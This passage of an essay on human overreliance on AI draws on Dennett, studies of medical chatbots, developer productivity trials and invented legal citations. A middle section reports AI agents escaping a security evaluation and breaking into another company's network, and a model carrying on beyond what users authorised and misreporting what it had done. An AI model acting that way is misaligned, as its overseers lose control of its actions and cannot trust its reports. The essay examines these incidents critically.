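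Weizenbaum's 1972 article gives a reason that depends less on how patients feel. When a computer decides, he wrote, no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", and there is nothing to argue with. His father used to settle disputes by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He made an exception for programs built on an explicit theory. Unless the algebra program Mathlab had a fault, someone who rejected its result would be disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, which people know how to discuss.

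This reason is strongest where the people affected are entitled to an explanation. A defendant may reasonably want a sentence that a judge can defend and an appeal court can examine, even if a machine's sentences would be more consistent. A patient with pneumonia, by contrast, mostly wants the right antibiotic. A language model can produce a justification for a sentence or a prescription, but Lindsey and colleagues found with a simple sum that the method a model describes may not be the one it used.

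In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgment. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Brian Cantwell Smith* (2020) gives his definition of reckoning as the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and of judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", suited to the situation. Smith expected reckoning systems to change the world but thought that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgment. In his account, a system with judgment must be able to tell being right about the world from being wrong about it, and must care about the difference.

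In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Smith's two main fears. The first was that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgment. Dennett reaches a similar conclusion, but he measures competence by results, whereas a reckoning system might get good results and still lack the judgment Smith thinks the task requires. Smith's second fear was that reckoning would impress people so much that they would expect less judgment from one another. Weizenbaum had seen something similar in the policy makers of his own time. According to Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, he quoted Hannah Arendt's remark that they "did not judge; they calculated".

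Smith's distinction is hard to apply because he gives no clear rule for sorting tasks into those that need judgment and those that need only reckoning, and much professional work can be described as either. A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay saw Smith's first fear coming true in legal practice, and mentioned invented case references that attorneys had not checked. But an invented reference is a failure of reckoning, which a search of the law reports would expose. People also often fall short of judgment as Smith describes it. A patient choosing between a caring doctor who is wrong in 10% of cases and an indifferent machine that is wrong in 2% would have good reason to prefer the machine.

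Kulveit and colleagues worry about machines that really are capable. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because they cannot function without people. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and keep them fairly content. If machines could do nearly all of this work better, those reasons would weaken. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, who would also have less money and fewer ways to resist.

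Their argument shares Dennett's third premise, that sensible steps can lead somewhere nobody would have chosen, but does not need his fourth. In the clinic, a machine that made no errors would replace the staff fastest. Better testing would prevent the outcome Dennett fears, but it would do little to stop the staff being replaced and might hasten it, since each successful test is a reason to hand over more authority.

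The two arguments also differ in what they assume about technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress. Dennett's argument does not need this assumption, because the danger he describes would remain if progress stopped and people went on overrating the machines they already had.

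### Reliability without understanding

Dennett's critics can ask why it matters that a machine understands nothing if it is reliable. Dennett would largely agree with this objection. According to Noë, a theme of his later book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* is that competence does not require comprehension. A navigation system can find a hotel without understanding anything about cities. Similarly, natural selection produces what looks like design without foresight, and a computer can carry out any computation without insight.

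Lack of understanding is a poor reason to reject a system with a long and relevant record, but it matters more in cases the record does not cover. For example, a system that has only learned which prescriptions usually follow which symptoms may not warn that a drug would be dangerous for an unusual patient. Testers can check for this by collecting unusual cases and testing the system on them.

Grave cases take effort to collect because they are rare in the records too. The clinic would need about 90 of them to estimate the machine's 60% accuracy to within ten percentage points, and it would have to go through roughly 1,800 cases to find that many. It could establish the accuracy in routine cases much sooner. So there will usually be a period when a system has a proven record in routine cases and almost none in grave ones, and people are most likely to give it too much authority in good faith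 during that period.

### Machines that are no longer clueless

"Clueless" fairly described most AI systems in 2015, but it does not fit GPT-6 Astra, given its results on unfamiliar games and very hard mathematics. Dennett described the contents of the black box as a "bizarrely truncated, two-dimensional fabric" produced by data-mining with no attempt at understanding. Whatever is inside Astra, no one would predict those results from that description.

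His conclusion can hold even if the systems are competent, because people can give any system more authority than its competence justifies. Astra is very able, but it still failed on nearly all the open Erdős problems, so a mathematician who treated it as an authority on such problems would be trusting it too much. People also tend to give harder work to better workers. If they raise their demands as fast as the systems improve, the gap between authority and competence may not narrow.

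As a system improves, its remaining errors can also become harder to catch. Someone who checks 50 answers from a system that is wrong one time in ten will almost certainly find a mistake. If the system is wrong one time in a thousand, the same check has only about a 5% chance of finding one, and most people would stop checking. Stopping is often the right decision, but not if the rare mistakes are serious.

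Even so, the improvement means that Dennett's followers now need current evidence for the fourth premise. In 2015 they could safely assume that a machine given wide authority would soon face tasks beyond its ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also warn about misplaced authority, need current evidence too.

The gravest danger may come from systems that really are competent. An incompetent system with authority makes mistakes, which people may notice and correct. A very capable system that pursues something other than what its users want can do so effectively and get round people who try to stop it. Dennett treated machines taking control as an urban legend, and Philosophy Break quotes his view that the task was "orders of magnitude larger" than enthusiasts had claimed.

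Recent incidents fall well short of a takeover, but they involved abilities that a system that only seemed competent would lack. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI's agents (systems that act as well as answer) escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September an agent that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. Nobody had given these systems authority to do what they did, so overestimating their competence was not the main mistake.

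### Capability and conduct

Dennett's argument therefore needs a second requirement besides competence. Before people let a system's output determine decisions, they need evidence that it can do the task reliably in the cases that matter and that its conduct is dependable. Dependable conduct means at least that the system stays within what its users have authorised and tells them accurately what it has done. Competence and dependable conduct are separate in people too, since an accountant who is extremely good at accounts may still embezzle.

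OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can be capable of complex tasks without being fit to do them with little supervision. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 for complex tasks with little human assistance, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also named a problem with how it reported its work to the user.

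Digital Trends reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. OpenAI had little reason to invent faults in a product it was about to sell, but these findings come from its own tests of a model the public could not try, so they are better evidence of the kind of failure than of how common it was.

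Either failure would spoil the clinic's best arrangement, which produced only 11 errors because the machine left the grave cases to a person. If the machine handled those cases too, without asking, the total would return to 29.5, even though its accuracy had not changed. If it also reported that it had referred them to the doctor, the clinic would not discover the problem until patients came to harm. Inaccurate reports also undermine the evidence of capability, since much of what users know about an agent's work comes from the agent's own reports.

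Training a system to keep within its limits can make it less useful. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a difficult task is complete. Jain described the problem as a trade-off, because an agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful but may also bypass a deliberate restriction. An agent that stopped to ask at every obstacle would be safer, but its users would soon tire of answering, and some would tell it to stop asking.

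The decision also counts against the idea that authority passes to machines automatically. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release a more capable model, but held it back because of how it behaved. The company was well placed to do this because it had found the faults before any customers depended on the model.

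## Whether people rely on systems beyond their capability

Overreliance means acting on a system's output where its capability does not warrant it. A survey of opinions cannot measure this, because someone can think far too highly of a chatbot but come to no harm if they never act on its answers. Researchers have to record which of the system's outputs were correct and what people did with them. They also need to count how often people reject correct output, because people who become more cautious tend to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

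### Medical questions from the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

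The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

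The transcripts show where the correct conditions got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from what users typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

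The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a correct condition. Conversations contained about two suggestions on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. By these figures, users left out the correct condition in roughly half of the conversations that mentioned one.

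That is closer to underreliance than to overreliance, and Bean and colleagues suggest that aversion to algorithms may be one cause. Individual users differed a lot. Two justified their choices by treating the model as humanlike, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some symptoms to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

Someone who preferred these chatbots to an internet search based only on the 94.9% figure would still have been wrong. The models could diagnose from a complete case written by doctors, but a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter can't give them one. Exam questions did not reveal this difference. In several cases, people using a model scored below 20% on the scenarios even when the model scored over 80% on questions about the relevant conditions. The researchers decided who used what, so the study does not show that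 people would choose a chatbot over a search engine.

The models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining the symptoms. Tests of later products have found other problems. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health sent more than half of emergencies for an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. In *SIM-UT* (2026), triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and a medical model recognised emergencies at first but often lowered the urgency when the user played down a symptom. Those users were simulated, and Bean and colleagues had found simulated users a poor guide to real ones. Neither test measured how many people would have followed the bad advice.

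People with medical training seem to benefit more from the models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which findings to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

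Better results overall can also hide overreliance. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis. Every model helped on balance, but all except one also did appreciable harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial with 46 physicians. The two findings in its title are compatible because a doctor who always follows a model that is right more often than she is will become more accurate overall, even though she will also make some mistakes she would not have made alone.

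### Developers who thought they were faster

Experienced professionals can misjudge a tool they use every day. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. On those tasks, the programmers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

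Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 without it, but a developer with the average belief would have guessed that it would have taken 149. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively.

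The developers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. Judging how much time AI saves or adds is much harder, because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI. People can easily mistake that for working faster, though some might reasonably choose to use AI even knowing that it was slower.

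These developers showed little sign of trusting bad code. They accepted less than 44% of what the tools produced, and other programmers usually reviewed the result. Their mistake was to keep using the tools on tasks where doing so slowed them down. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, because the developers were working on large, mature projects they already knew well, where AI could do little to help.

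Newer tools have probably changed the result, but nobody has measured by how much. METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no saving. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR therefore thinks the true saving was larger.

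In early 2026, 349 technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made them faster, with a median estimate of three times. Their median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people claimed that AI had raised the value of their work at least tenfold. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The workers surveyed may well be faster with AI, but the 2025 trial is a reason not to rely on their estimates of how much faster.

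### Invented cases in court

Courts keep the best public record of people acting on false output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false cases instead of correcting them. By 17 May 2026, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 cases from around the world in which a court had found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. It normally leaves out mere allegations.

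The American part of the database has grown quickly. Langham (2026) counts 37 cases for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to late July. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software, reports that the database had 1,492 American entries by 12 October, 587 of them involving a lawyer. Most of the others involve people representing themselves, who accounted for 405 of Langham's 668 cases for 2026. That count also includes four judges and two expert witnesses.

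Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. An invented case is fairly easy to detect because a search finds nothing, but somebody has to read the decision to notice that a real case has been misdescribed. The proportions may therefore reflect which errors courts notice more than how often the models make each kind.

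Penalties vary widely. Langham counts 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals in 2025, so fewer than one case in five led to a fine. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges were not imposing large fines on people without a lawyer. By contrast, ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that one attorney's conduct in Oregon led to $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

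One of the harshest outcomes came in a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. The defendant's lawyer cited 60 cases in a brief, and 14 of them did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had AI review the brief three times but never checked the citations himself. After the court challenged him, he filed two more documents with false citations. The judge decided the case against his client, and in October 2026 awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who reported the problem.

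The list shows that overreliance happens, since somebody in each case gave a court material they had not properly checked. It cannot show how common this is, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose courts find 700 bad filings in a year. That would be one in 100 if people used AI for 70,000 filings, but one in 10,000 if they used it for seven million. Charlotin says he does not track all use of AI in court filings, or even all false citations.

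The growth of the list also doesn't show that people are becoming more careless. American cases rose about fourteenfold from 2024 to 2025. The same rise would have occurred if people were just as careful as before but made seven times as many filings with AI, and courts became twice as likely to notice a false citation. The list leaves out false citations that no one noticed and filings in which a lawyer found the error in time.

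### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists had found evidence of both too little and too much trust in machines before chatbots were common. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human. Some of the experiments used forecasts of how well students would do on a business course. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also watched it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

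Abandoning a system after one mistake is usually a poor policy. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers, so people who follow this policy will soon abandon most good systems. If their own judgement is right 80% of the time, they will then make twice as many mistakes as the system would have.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, receives advice of 180 and settles on 170 has moved halfway. People moved further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from other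 people.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had seen the algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues gave their participants no such feedback. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

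Chatbot users often get little of the feedback that put Dietvorst's participants off. An invented citation looks like a real one until somebody searches for it, and the developers in METR's trial never saw how long a task would have taken without AI. Such users are more like Logg's participants, and may keep trusting a system that they would trust less if they saw its mistakes. Bean's participants did not learn whether the answers were right either, yet they passed over many correct suggestions, perhaps because they weighed these against their own ideas about a familiar symptom.

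Neither tendency is overreliance in itself, since following an algorithm is sensible if it is more accurate than the alternative. Both studies used plain numerical advice, so people can give a machine's advice too much or too little weight even when the machine has no humanlike manner.

### How far a humanlike manner is to blame

To show that a humanlike manner causes overreliance, researchers would have to vary the manner while keeping the system's ability the same, then observe whether people followed more of its wrong answers. Few studies come close to this design. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some used a self-driving car, and others used the same car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the humanlike version more, and only the humanlike features could explain the difference. But the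 car drove competently in both cases, so their trust was not misplaced.

The experiments with long explanations and imitated style, described earlier, also changed how answers looked without improving them. They measured people's confidence and ratings, which often influence what people do, but not their actions themselves. Length and an authoritative tone are also not specifically human, since a printed manual can have both.

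Bean's study, METR's trial and the court cases show misplaced trust or poor use of a tool, but they don't show that humanlike features were the cause, because none of them compared a humanlike version of the system with a plainer one. The lawyers in *Mata* may have been impressed by ChatGPT's conversation, or they may have believed the citations because they looked like legal citations. There is reasonably good evidence that humanlike features increase trust, but little evidence that they make people follow wrong answers.

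### Remedies

A remedy for overreliance is most useful if it makes people reject wrong answers while they keep following right ones. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user follows 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, or 72 and 14. A warning then makes her more suspicious of every answer, so she follows 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, or 56 and 10. She now follows four fewer wrong answers but also 16 fewer right ones, so the warning is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

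**Stated uncertainty** can do better than this if it appears on the doubtful answers, as Steyvers and colleagues' results suggested. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested stated uncertainty on 404 people who answered medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person phrases like the one in the title, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They still followed some of the wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

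**Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's** gives them something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other designs, which made people wait for the system's suggestion or ask for it. Among 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation to each suggestion did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. The people who most need help may therefore get less of it, and a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to use these designs.

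Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The study was small, but these radiologists showed the same blanket suspicion as the user in the example above, who also lost correct answers.

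**Less humanlike design** has the weakest direct evidence. The driving experiment suggests that removing a name and a voice would lower trust, though presumably in good systems as well as bad ones. Kim's result suggests a drawback, because expressions of doubt were more effective in the first person, which is the more humanlike form. An impersonal design would not have helped METR's developers much, because a code editor already bears little resemblance to a person.

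Companies may also lose by making a chatbot less agreeable. *SIM-UT* cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which users rated flattering, compliant answers as better and more trustworthy. A user who has played down her symptoms will probably be pleased when the chatbot agrees, so the company can't tell from her satisfaction whether the advice was safe.

For court filings, the obvious remedy is to look up the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also reports that specialised legal research tools, which search a collection of documents before answering, still produced false material 17% to 33% of the time in a study published in 2025. Looking up a case works regardless of how the answer sounds or how the user feels about the machine. A diagnosis is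 harder to verify, and a patient at home may have no comparable source to check it against.

### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Dennett made a different argument, comparing humanlike AI to counterfeit money. He said societies have always treated counterfeiting money as a very serious crime because it undermines the trust they depend on. AI now lets anyone make "counterfeit people who can pass for real" online, and he thought these would damage something more important than money, people's capacity to reason with one another.

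Dennett traced the danger to what he called the intentional stance, the habit of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. People adopt it towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and he thought this "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". He wanted laws against making counterfeit people or passing them on, with heavy penalties for the companies responsible. He also proposed a kind of watermark, like the patterns on banknotes that stop photocopiers from copying them.

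In 2015 Dennett worried that people overrate machines, and in 2023 that they mistake machines for human beings. A counterfeit person can do harm whatever its level of competence, though a thousand fake voters may mislead a town more if they argue well than if they argue badly. The comparison with counterfeit money suits cases like this, in which someone passes off a machine as a person.

The comparison with counterfeit money fits an openly labelled chatbot less well, because a chatbot that translates well is still useful when everyone knows what it is, whereas a counterfeit note is worthless. Dennett's remedy, a watermark, is also in tension with his diagnosis. If even experts cannot help treating a fluent machine as a person, they will still respond to it that way when a watermark identifies it as a machine, much as people did with ELIZA.

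### Disclosure laws

Several governments now require some machines to identify themselves, though none has gone as far as Dennett wanted.

| Law | In effect since | Main duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote; a clear disclosure avoids liability |
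| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | January 2026 | Operators must state that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must by default remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours |
| China's rules on humanlike interactive services | July 2026 | The draft of December 2025 required a prominent notice that the user was dealing with AI, and a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use |

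Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must generally say that the content is artificial. This is the closest of the four to Dennett's watermark. Because obvious cases are exempt, the duty to identify a chatbot adds little for someone who has deliberately opened one. It matters more on a telephone line or a customer-service page, where the other party might be a person.

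Disclosure can change behaviour a great deal in those settings. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient human workers, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbots identified themselves at the start. Customers cared what they were talking to, and had been acting on a false belief about it. The disclosure, however, gave them no new information about the loan or how well the chatbot understood it.

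Telling people that AI was involved can also make them distrust good advice. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed people identical medical advice with different labels. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed that AI had been involved, and were less willing to follow it.

These laws would not have prevented the mistakes described in this section. Bean's participants knew they were using a language model, METR's developers had chosen their own tools, and the lawyers in *Mata* had gone to ChatGPT for their research. Disclosing that a system is an AI does not tell users what it can do. A notice about capability would have to be much more specific. For the chatbots in Bean's study, it might have stated that people who used them named a relevant condition only about a third of the time and would have done better with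 their usual methods.
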